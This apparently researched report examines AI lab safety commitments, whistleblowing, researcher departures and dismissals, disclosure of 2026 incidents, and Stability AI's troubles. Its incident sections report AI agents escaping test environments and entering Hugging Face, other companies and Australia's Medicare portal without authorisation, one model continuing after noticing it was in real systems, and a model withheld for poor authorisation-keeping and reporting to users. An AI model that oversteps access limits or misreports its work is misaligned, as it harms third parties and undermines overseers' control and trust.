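OpenAI later changed the terms of the pledge. After US senators asked in the summer of 2024 whether the company would honour it, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. In 2023, OpenAI had described the superalignment team's research as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, but under Altman's version both kinds of work could count towards the 20%. According to Tech Brew, Altman said in The New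 Yorker's article that his outlook did not fit much traditional thinking about AI safety, but that OpenAI would continue to run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones.

OpenAI's pledge is public, but the evidence that the company fell short of it comes from anonymous insiders. Enough of them gave consistent accounts to make their reports of the refusals believable. Those accounts can't establish how much OpenAI spent on safety outside their team, and the company does not appear to have published the figures.

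### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter entitled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted AI companies to make four commitments:

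- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by taking away vested financial benefits.
- They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
- They would allow staff to discuss risks openly as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against someone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

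The first demand addressed the exit agreements that OpenAI had just abandoned. The last went much further, because it would sometimes let an employee decide that the public's need to know outweighed a promise of confidentiality. A company could reasonably object that employees will misjudge this, and the signatories could reply that the company will also misjudge it, in its own favour.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the allegations accompanying the whistleblowers' letter thin. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made one specific complaint in The New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time but later acknowledged that such a test had taken place. OpenAI responded to the letter by defending its safety record, agreeing that debate was important and pointing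 to a hotline for anonymous concerns.

As Platformer noted, the signatories' confidentiality agreements may explain the letter's lack of detail. Readers can't tell whether the signatories know of serious problems or merely fear them. The letter is good evidence that thirteen people in the industry wanted more freedom to speak, but it gives little indication of what they would have disclosed.

### How many safety staff left

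By late May 2024, Kahn had counted at least six safety researchers who had recently left OpenAI, besides Leike and Sutskever. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. Kokotajlo gave the most widely repeated count in an interview for the same article. He said that about 30 people had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI and that about 16 remained, which means about 14 people, or about 47%, had left.

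Kokotajlo knew the people involved, but he had left in April and was estimating from outside. His percentage also depends on whom he included. In May, Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that many dozens of OpenAI employees were still working on safety. If 70 people in this broader group stayed and the same 14 left, one in six left. Kokotajlo's narrower group is better for judging research on future systems, while the broader group is more relevant to whether OpenAI tests its current products properly.

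Counts of departures can also mix resignations with dismissals. In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported, citing The Information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, and Izmailov had worked on it before moving to reasoning research. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Whoever is right, the firings aren't evidence that either man had lost faith in OpenAI's safety work, though they are evidence of how the company treated an alleged leak.

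### The dismissals of 2026

A similar dispute broke out two years later, at a much tenser time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's main technical contact there. His colleague Mikita Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and researchers use this chain of thought to catch misbehaviour.

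On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal first reported that the company had dismissed three researchers. OpenAI did not name them, but according to Mint, people familiar with the matter identified them to the Journal as Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

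In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It referred to a pattern of misconduct but did not specify the information. On 9 October its research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces their statement in full. The leaders also wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. They praised the three researchers' work and said that contracts with outside safety assessors were nearly complete. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had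 not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers said OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled, and all three denied sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak said a manager had objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who helped METR, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked it to remove her access nearly a year earlier, had opened a sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight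 groups, the three urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors.

The most detailed account is the Journal's later article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Its reporters wrote that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denied being the source of any confidential information in The Information's article.

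The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Korbak doesn't dispute using Signal, and says disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI doesn't dispute that the three had pressed for more outside oversight. They disagree about whether any secrets left the company and why OpenAI acted. OpenAI may have had both motives, enforcing a real policy more harshly against people whose campaigning had become a nuisance, but this would be hard to prove even with the whole investigation file.

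Nobody has published evidence of the alleged breach, so OpenAI's main claim rests on the company's word. Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit are respectable reasons for withholding details, but the claim remains just as hard to verify. The researchers' accounts are good evidence of what managers told them and much weaker evidence of what managers privately intended. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni wrote that part of him hoped it had been a badly run investigation, mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer. The disappearing messages might have shown a leak or cleared the people who sent them, so their absence helps neither side.

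Wang's case is particularly hard to follow. She says OpenAI gave her a reason unrelated to outside safety groups, and the spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI has not said what it objected to.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, as one would expect given OpenAI's record. Past conduct is a fair reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence of what was in the Signal chats. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November.

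### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, a few weeks before the OpenAI dismissals. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X about Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on safety, and he thought that work was going too fast.

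Jacob Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to win would do to companies as the race continued. Fortune's full headline referred to what he had seen in three years at "the lab", so readers could easily have taken his resignation as an exposé of Anthropic, but he had divided those years between two companies. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and left before any of his equity there vested.

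Reporters treated Coxon's exit differently from Leike's because the two made different kinds of claims. Leike had complained about a specific resource that OpenAI had publicly promised, so Kahn could ask other people whether the team had received it. Coxon was making a forecast about an industry. Journalists could repeat it, interview him and ask others whether they agreed, but they had no broken promise to investigate. His case shows that a departure can attract enormous attention without any investigative finding behind it, but it can't show that the press is gentler with Anthropic.

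The most informative response came from Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, and is quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Senior employees rarely say this about their own company's work, and he had little to gain by it. But he was describing an unsolved problem, not a decline in effort. When OpenAI was founding a team and promising it resources in 2023, it also wrote that it had no solution.

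### Does an exodus mean that safety declined?

A few days after Leike left, Salib made the fullest case that the departures were evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its support for safety work. He argued that people who sincerely feared an AI catastrophe would otherwise have stayed. OpenAI had the most advanced models, excellent researchers and enormous resources, so it was arguably the best place to work on preventing a catastrophe, and a good place from which to raise the alarm. He thought it implausible that the team had simply become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to other prestigious research at OpenAI.

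The argument depends on researchers having no good alternative, but Leike went to Anthropic, where he could continue similar research. A researcher might make that move because OpenAI had become hopeless, or because a competitor offered somewhat better conditions. Sutskever had a different reason to leave, since he had voted to fire the chief executive, who then returned.

Other people's reasons for leaving don't fit the argument either. Schulman also moved to Anthropic, and wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he left. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was on leave from his university to work with the superalignment team, and wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that his two years would end that summer anyway. A count of the team's losses at the end of 2024 could still have included him.

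Aaronson also disagreed with the darker accounts of the company. He had never seen OpenAI's leaders laugh at people who took safety seriously, and he found his colleagues earnest about the mission. He acknowledged that his sample was skewed because he had mostly dealt with people who cared about safety. He also thought it fair to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives, which his colleagues' sincerity doesn't settle.

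The normal rate of departures is also missing, and without it we can't tell whether 14 departures from a group of 30 are remarkable. If a research group ordinarily loses 15% of its members a year, a group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months, or six at twice that rate. If Kokotajlo's count is roughly right, ordinary turnover doesn't explain the departures.

But 2024 was an unusual year at OpenAI. The board had tried and failed to remove Altman, and the company had then broken up a team, which tends to make people leave whatever the reason for it. The safety staff departures should be compared with turnover among OpenAI's other researchers over the same months, but nobody has published that figure. Murati and McGrew, whose jobs were not in safety, also left that year.

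Counts of departures also leave out hiring. Goldman wrote that hundreds of people had joined OpenAI since the end of 2022, often in product, sales and marketing. Safety staff could have become a smaller share of the company even if none had left. Their number could also have grown if OpenAI hired more of them than it lost. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, raised the possibility that spreading the superalignment researchers across the wider research division would help, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A team's headcount can't show whether the change helped or harmed safety work, because the same work might continue elsewhere under another name.

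One resignation can be real evidence that a lab's commitment to safety is falling without being conclusive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks OpenAI's commitment was equally likely to be falling or holding steady, and that someone in Leike's position would resign in protest with a probability of 60% if it was falling and 20% if it was steady. His resignation is then three times as likely if commitment was falling, so it should raise the reader's confidence that it was falling from 50% to 75%.

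It is a mistake to repeat the step for every person who leaves. Treating ten departures as separate evidence of the same strength would produce odds of about 59,000 to one. But the departures of 2024 had shared causes, and some of the people who left had worked closely together and would have discussed whether to go. After the first few, each additional departure adds much less evidence.

The people who talk to reporters are not a random sample either. Satisfied employees have little reason to contact a journalist, and until May 2024 the exit agreements discouraged unhappy ones from speaking. Once OpenAI stopped enforcing those agreements, more criticism would have appeared even if nothing inside the company had changed. A rise in the number of public critics after that date is therefore a poor measure of how OpenAI's conduct changed.

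Very little of this reporting rests on documents. The exceptions are OpenAI's pledge and the public letters and statements, which show only what their writers claimed. The reports that requests for computing power were refused come from several people with direct knowledge. Leike's view of the safety culture, Kokotajlo's loss of trust and Coxon's sense that the labs are gambling are impressions.

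Accounts of particular decisions are more useful for judging whether safety declined. According to Constantin, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This is also a claim from insiders, but it concerns a specific decision that messages or meeting notes could confirm.

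Surveys of current employees would also help, since they don't depend on anyone resigning. The closest substitute so far is a 2026 petition asking the US government to slow AI development. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed it, which she guessed was 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading AI companies. Her guess implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The petition suggests that many more people are worried than the few dozen whose departures made the news, but it doesn't show what the employees who didn't sign think.

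## Who first told the public when a leading lab's product or security failed?

Reporters were first to tell the public in eight of the thirteen cases below. They did best with hurried testing, internal rules and disregarded warnings, which people outside a company can't see. Five of the cases are from 2026 and involve AI agents from four leading labs that got into other organisations' computers without permission. Reporters were first in two of those, and the public heard about the other three from a victim, a prime minister and the lab involved.

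Each delay is the time from the event to the first public account. Where only the month of the event is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Case | Event | Public | Delay | Who came first | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder in an OpenAI staff forum | Early 2023 | 4 July 2024 | More than a year | Reporters (The New York Times) | Said no customer data was involved |
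| Hurried safety testing of GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12 July 2024 | About 2 months | Reporters (The Washington Post) | Denied cutting corners |
| Meta's rules for its chatbots | Unknown | 14 August 2025 | Unknown | Reporters (Reuters) | Confirmed the document, removed passages |
| Death of Alexander Taylor, a ChatGPT user | Late April 2025 | 13 June 2025 | About 7 weeks | Reporters (The New York Times) | Said it was working on the problem |
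| Death of Adam Raine, a ChatGPT user | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 days | Court filing | Promised parental controls, denied liability |
| OpenAI models' intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–12 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 4 to 5 days | Victim | Named its own models on 21 July |
| Claude models' intrusions at three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 91 to 120 days | Company | Stopped its cyber tests, contacted victims |
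| Meta model's intrusion at another company | Unknown | 5 August 2026 | Unknown | Reporters (The Information) | Confirmed it, promised a full account |
| Gemini's intrusions at three companies | May 2026 | 18 September 2026 | 110 to 140 days | Reporters (The Wall Street Journal) | Confirmed it, said it had not needed announcing |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 97 days | Official body | Told the government after 84 days |
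| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | 28 September 2026 | Unknown | Company and reporters, same day | Said the model fell short in tests |
| OpenAI staff's warnings about test monitoring | Months before July 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Several months | Reporters (The New York Times) | Said it took concerns seriously |
| OpenAI staff's warnings about access to secrets | From before late 2022 | 3 November 2026 | About 4 years | Reporters (Reuters) | Defended its security, announced more work |

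### What only insiders could see

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Anonymous sources told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were over. A member of the team responsible for the tests agreed the schedule had been tight but said a week was enough. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

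These accounts are compatible because a rushed test can still be complete. The Post did not identify a danger that slower testing would have caught. The party is more worrying, because testers will find it much harder to argue for a delay if the company has already planned the celebration.

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained a written Meta policy of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say, which permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The document doesn't show how often the chatbots held such conversations, but it does show that the company had approved of them. Offensive replies alone could not have established this, because any chatbot sometimes breaks its rules and outsiders would normally have assumed a malfunction.

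The New York Times needed a source inside OpenAI to report the 2023 intrusion there, because there was no outside victim who might have spoken up. According to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish summary of the Times' report, an intruder got into a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the forum held no customer data.

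### Deaths linked to ChatGPT

Reporters wrote about deaths linked to ChatGPT before any family sued OpenAI over one. In June 2025 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described the case of Alexander Taylor, a Florida man with a history of serious mental illness who had become absorbed in conversations with ChatGPT and whom police shot dead that April. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI on 26 August, 74 days after her article. Hill published a long article about Raine the same day. She had interviewed his family, so she evidently knew about the case before the filing.

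Two days later The Wall Street Journal reported on a murder-suicide that had happened in Connecticut three weeks earlier. The victim's estate sued in December. Lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on 6 November, four of them over deaths. On 23 November Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries published their investigation, in which they had found nearly 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom had died.

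Police and neighbours may know about a death, but usually only the family and OpenAI can read the chat history that records ChatGPT's possible part in it. Whether the public first learned of a case from a newspaper or a court therefore depended largely on whether the family first called a reporter or a lawyer, so who came first matters less here than it seems to.

Lawsuits and reporting produce different evidence. A family's lawyers can quote the chats at length in a complaint, but they choose the passages. A reporter can look for similar cases and ask people inside the company what they knew. Neither can easily establish that the chatbot caused a death, and OpenAI has denied in court that it caused Raine's. On the day of the suit, however, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, though this did not settle what happened in Raine's case.

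### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. The company had reported the intrusion to the police but didn't know whose AI it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models, including one it had not released, were responsible.

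OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its role, since nobody had publicly named it. It wrote that its own security team had noticed the activity, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun investigating when the two companies' teams made contact. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not managed to analyse it.

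Journalists then pressed for details, as did executives at other AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman avoided questions about the incident at a media round table on 23 July. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report, without giving a date. The pressure may have changed little, because the company had already said on 21 July that it would share more once its investigation was complete. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also got into four accounts on other services during the incident.

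Hugging Face's notice led, directly or indirectly, to most of the summer's other disclosures. Anthropic began checking its own tests because of OpenAI's statement. OpenAI started a wider review of its agents, which turned up the Medicare case. Irregular, a firm that runs security tests for several labs, alerted Google to its incidents after the news about Hugging Face. Reporters later revealed some of these cases, but the companies had looked for them because a victim decided to publish.

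### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, Meta and Google each had a model that entered real companies' systems during an exercise with Irregular that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. Their disclosures are easier to compare than most because the underlying mistake was similar and all three labs learned of it at about the same time.

Anthropic was the first to make its three incidents public. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing, so unlike Hugging Face, they could not have warned anyone. Without Anthropic's disclosure, the incidents might well have stayed secret.

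Anthropic also defended itself. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, and listed how they differed from OpenAI's. But it also reported that one older model had recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on, although Anthropic had little interest in publicising this. The company said it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

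Jyoti Mann of The Information was first to report that a Meta model called Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and changed something there, citing people familiar with the incident. The case is often grouped with Anthropic's as an admission by the lab, but Meta confirmed it only after Mann's report. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) dates that report to Thursday 6 August. However, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) quoted Meta's confirmation on the Wednesday, so the earlier date must be right. A Meta spokesperson told Osmonbekov that the company would publish "a full retrospective once we have all the facts".

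Irregular later said it had notified all the affected labs in late July. Meta had therefore probably known for one to two weeks when the story appeared. The dates alone don't rule out that Meta was preparing its own announcement.

Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reported that Irregular told Google in late July about intrusions in May, and that Google said nothing publicly about them until The Wall Street Journal asked. When the Journal published its story on 18 September, Google had known for at least 49 days, compared with six days for Anthropic.

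Google argued that the matter did not warrant disclosure because its model had done no damage and had stopped when it detected its mistake. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. It had also informed the three companies and the federal authorities, who had the most immediate need to know. But the three companies had not invited people to test their defences, as companies that run bug bounties do. The public also had an interest in how reliably the leading labs could contain their models, and a reader in August would have thought that three labs had this problem when four did.

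The press has a stronger claim to have forced a confirmation in this case than in any other in the table. Google had decided not to make an announcement and later defended that decision, so there is little reason to think it would have spoken publicly if the newspaper hadn't asked.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent got in after the portal denied it some information. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

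OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, the company said it became aware of the access in August. It therefore took 44 to 74 days to notice what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. It then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. That second delay was a choice, though checking what the agent had touched would have taken some of the time.

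The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that the notice was an email to a public mailbox. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, passed it to the national cyber security centre five days later. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the prime minister's announcement, which he made in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

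By then the government had held the information for 13 days. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", but Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later used emails and texts to show that there were delays in Canberra too. Reporters began covering the breach after the announcement, and their most useful contribution was to check the government's timeline as well as the company's.

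### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed in testing, before the public could use it. The New York Times attributed the news of 28 September to the company, while Reuters credited The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users, according to CBS News. A company has less reason to hide a decision like this than an intrusion, because the decision shows caution, even if the test results reflect badly on the company.

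The following day, The New York Times revealed two employees' warnings about poor monitoring, which House Democrats later cited. The reporters had seen the messages, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's republished copy of the report. The employees said no extra security measures followed. A spokesman replied that OpenAI took such concerns seriously and had slowed some development, but recognised "a need to move faster".

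Messages written before the intrusion are valuable because hindsight can't have changed them, but they don't show how unusual the warnings were. Employees at a company of OpenAI's size will raise many concerns, and newspapers report the ones that precede a disaster. To judge whether executives were reckless, a reader would need to know how many similar warnings they received and how often they acted on them.

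Outside researchers described a similar reluctance to listen. In July the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI that it could get into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to the researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. A nonprofit reported a serious flaw in September and received $500. It said its report had stalled until it contacted friends at OpenAI.

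In the November Reuters report that NDTV republished, five people said that staff had raised concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Their main complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. After the 2023 intrusion, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner shared a memo on the subject with some directors, which he had titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

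Reuters had broader evidence than The New York Times but relied more on people's recollections. OpenAI disputed part of the account, saying that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted storage and that the shared code did not include its model weights. It did not deny that employees had complained.

After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced new internal security work. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports that the 3 November post also offered outside researchers up to $172,000 for exceptional findings. The timing suggests that Reuters' questions at least affected when OpenAI made the announcement. But they can't explain all of the security work, because one of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had already moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August.

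### Passing on a company's account

When a company or a government speaks first, most newspapers repeat its statement. For example, Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, relayed Altman's statement to readers of the German broadcaster DW. Such stories reach many people who would never read a company's blog, but they do little to examine the company's account.

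Reporters can improve on companies' accounts without a leak. The Record compared the statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face and found that they described the start of the intrusion differently. It also listed what OpenAI had left out, including which data its models had reached and how long they had been inside before anyone noticed.

Outlets that repeat a story can also add errors. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop when it realised it was accessing real companies. According to Anthropic, this was true of one of three models. Another wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Rediff's headline called Google's case the first known AI "breakout", although three other labs had already confirmed one.

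### How the choice of cases affects the count

These thirteen cases are well known and are not a random sample. Some are in the table because they were successful investigations, so it would be circular to conclude from them that reporters are usually the first to tell the public.

Including less famous cases changes the result. Rambler's *OpenAI предупредила об утечке данных некоторых пользователей ChatGPT* described a breach at one of OpenAI's suppliers in November 2025, which OpenAI announced to the affected customers. In the autumn of 2026, the company published six reports of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to CBS News, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion. With these three additions, reporters came first in eight of sixteen cases, or 50% instead of 62%. Adding Forbes' 2025 report on the privacy of conversations with xAI's Grok would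 raise the share to 53%. Companies also announce many small faults that hardly anyone covers, so a complete list would probably show that they disclosed most failures themselves, though not the most embarrassing ones.

Several classifications are debatable. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, but OpenAI revealed the fact that made it world news. The New York Times and Reuters reports on staff warnings overlap enough that a stricter count might treat them as one case. Nine of the thirteen rows concern OpenAI, so the table shows much more about how its failures become public than about how Google's or Meta's do, and it shows nothing about xAI's.

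The delays also skew short, because a failure has no disclosure date until somebody discloses it. The slowest cases, including any that the labs are still keeping secret, are missing.

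## What do we know about smaller developers, and would the same conduct be noticed there?

The public knows far less about smaller developers than about OpenAI, and the same conduct would probably be harder to notice there. A harmful product can still become public, as at Character.AI, and so can a fight with investors, as at Stability AI. But exit contracts and neglected safety work are visible mostly to staff, and a small company has few former staff who might talk.

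### Six companies and five questions

Reporters have established what departing OpenAI employees had to sign, how many safety staff left, what resources safety work received, how the company tested a model before release, and what its leaders fought over. The same questions apply to six smaller developers. Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, sell language models, mainly to businesses. Midjourney and Stability AI make image generators. Character.AI runs an app in which people chat with invented characters. Safe Superintelligence is a research lab that Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI.

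In the table, "nothing found" means that the articles and court papers consulted about a company don't contain an answer to the question. "Not searched" means that the comparison didn't cover that question. Neither entry is evidence about how the company behaves.

| Question | OpenAI | Stability AI | Character.AI | Mistral, Cohere, Midjourney and Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit terms | Lifelong ban on criticism, backed by a threat to vested equity | Not searched | Nothing found | Not searched |
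| Safety staff | Nearly half of one group left, by one estimate | Not searched | Nothing found | Not searched |
| Resources for safety work | One team got much less computing power than it expected | Nothing found | Nothing found | Not searched |
| Testing before release | About a week for GPT-4o | Nothing found | A lawsuit alleged an untested product, then settled | Not searched |
| Leadership disputes | Altman's dismissal and return | An investor demanded the founder's removal, and he later resigned | Founders left for Google in 2024, no dispute found | Not searched |

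The companies' own publications are unlikely to fill the gaps. 5WPR (2026), a public relations agency, compared how 15 AI companies communicate and found that Midjourney publishes practically no figures on its revenue, users or business customers. It also judged that Stability AI, Character.AI and Mistral disclose less than their size would suggest. Secrecy isn't limited to small companies, since the agency also ranked xAI and Meta's AI business among the most opaque. 5WPR sells communications advice, so it benefits if AI companies seem to need it. Publishing all these figures still wouldn't reveal what employees sign when they leave.

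### Forbes and Stability AI

In June 2023 Forbes showed that reporters can investigate a small developer in depth when it examined Stability AI, a London company with about 100 employees. Stability AI had become famous in August 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and within weeks it raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Forbes interviewed more than 30 people and accused the founder, Emad Mostaque, of a series of exaggerations. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) sets out the accusations alongside his published reply.

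The accusation about partners is the best supported. Forbes reported that Mostaque's pitches to investors listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners of Stability AI. UNESCO said its only connection was a Covid-19 data project from the company's early days, and the other three had no record of any partnership. According to PetaPixel, Mostaque's reply did not address this.

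Mostaque did answer the charge that he had taken credit for other people's work. Researchers at two German universities wrote the program that became Stable Diffusion, and Stability AI supplied a supercomputer. Björn Ommer, the professor who led the research, told Forbes that as far as he knew, the company hadn't heard of the program when his group created it. Forbes also found that Stability AI's press releases had left out the program's origins. Mostaque said the company had repeatedly described itself in public as one of several collaborators, which may well be true but doesn't explain the omission.

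Forbes also alleged that Mostaque had boasted of an 80% discount from Amazon's cloud computing business. A Stability AI spokesperson said there was no special deal, and three former employees said Amazon had threatened to cut the company off over millions of dollars in unpaid bills. Mostaque said the two companies had a strategic alliance but acknowledged "some payment timing issues" that had since been resolved. A former employee later told Fortune that the company cleared a backlog of payments to Amazon only after its big investors stepped in. The debts therefore seem to have been real, though the accounts differ on how serious they were.

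Two other charges are harder to assess. Forbes reported that Mostaque claimed in pitches to have had a part in creating Midjourney, whose founder, David Holz, said Mostaque had only made a very small donation. Mostaque replied that the two companies had discussed joint products and that he had always described Midjourney as independent in his pitches. Forbes also wrote that he did not have the Oxford master's degree he claimed. Oxford gives this degree to its graduates without further coursework, and Mostaque said he had never collected his degrees. His claim was wrong, but investors could learn little from it about whether his company was sound.

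### What followed the Forbes article

The later events are well documented, mostly by Bloomberg and Fortune:

- **13 July 2023.** Hodes's *Complaint* (2023) opened a lawsuit against Mostaque and the company. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder, said that Mostaque had tricked him into selling his stake months before the big funding round. Futurism put the stake at 15%. Mostaque and the company disputed the allegations.
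- **August 2023.** Bloomberg reported that a disorganised culture had driven away several senior recruits.
- **5 October 2023.** Coatue, a New York hedge fund and one of the two lead investors, gave up its board seat. A source attributed this to a conflict of interest over a new investment by the chipmaker Intel, not to a quarrel.
- **24 October 2023.** Coatue wrote to the company's leaders and called for Mostaque to step down.
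- **29 November 2023.** Bergen and Metz (2023), in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*, made the letter public. They also reported that the company had been spending about $8 million a month, while a post by Mostaque put its revenue for August at $1.2 million. A spokesperson denied that the company was trying to sell itself.
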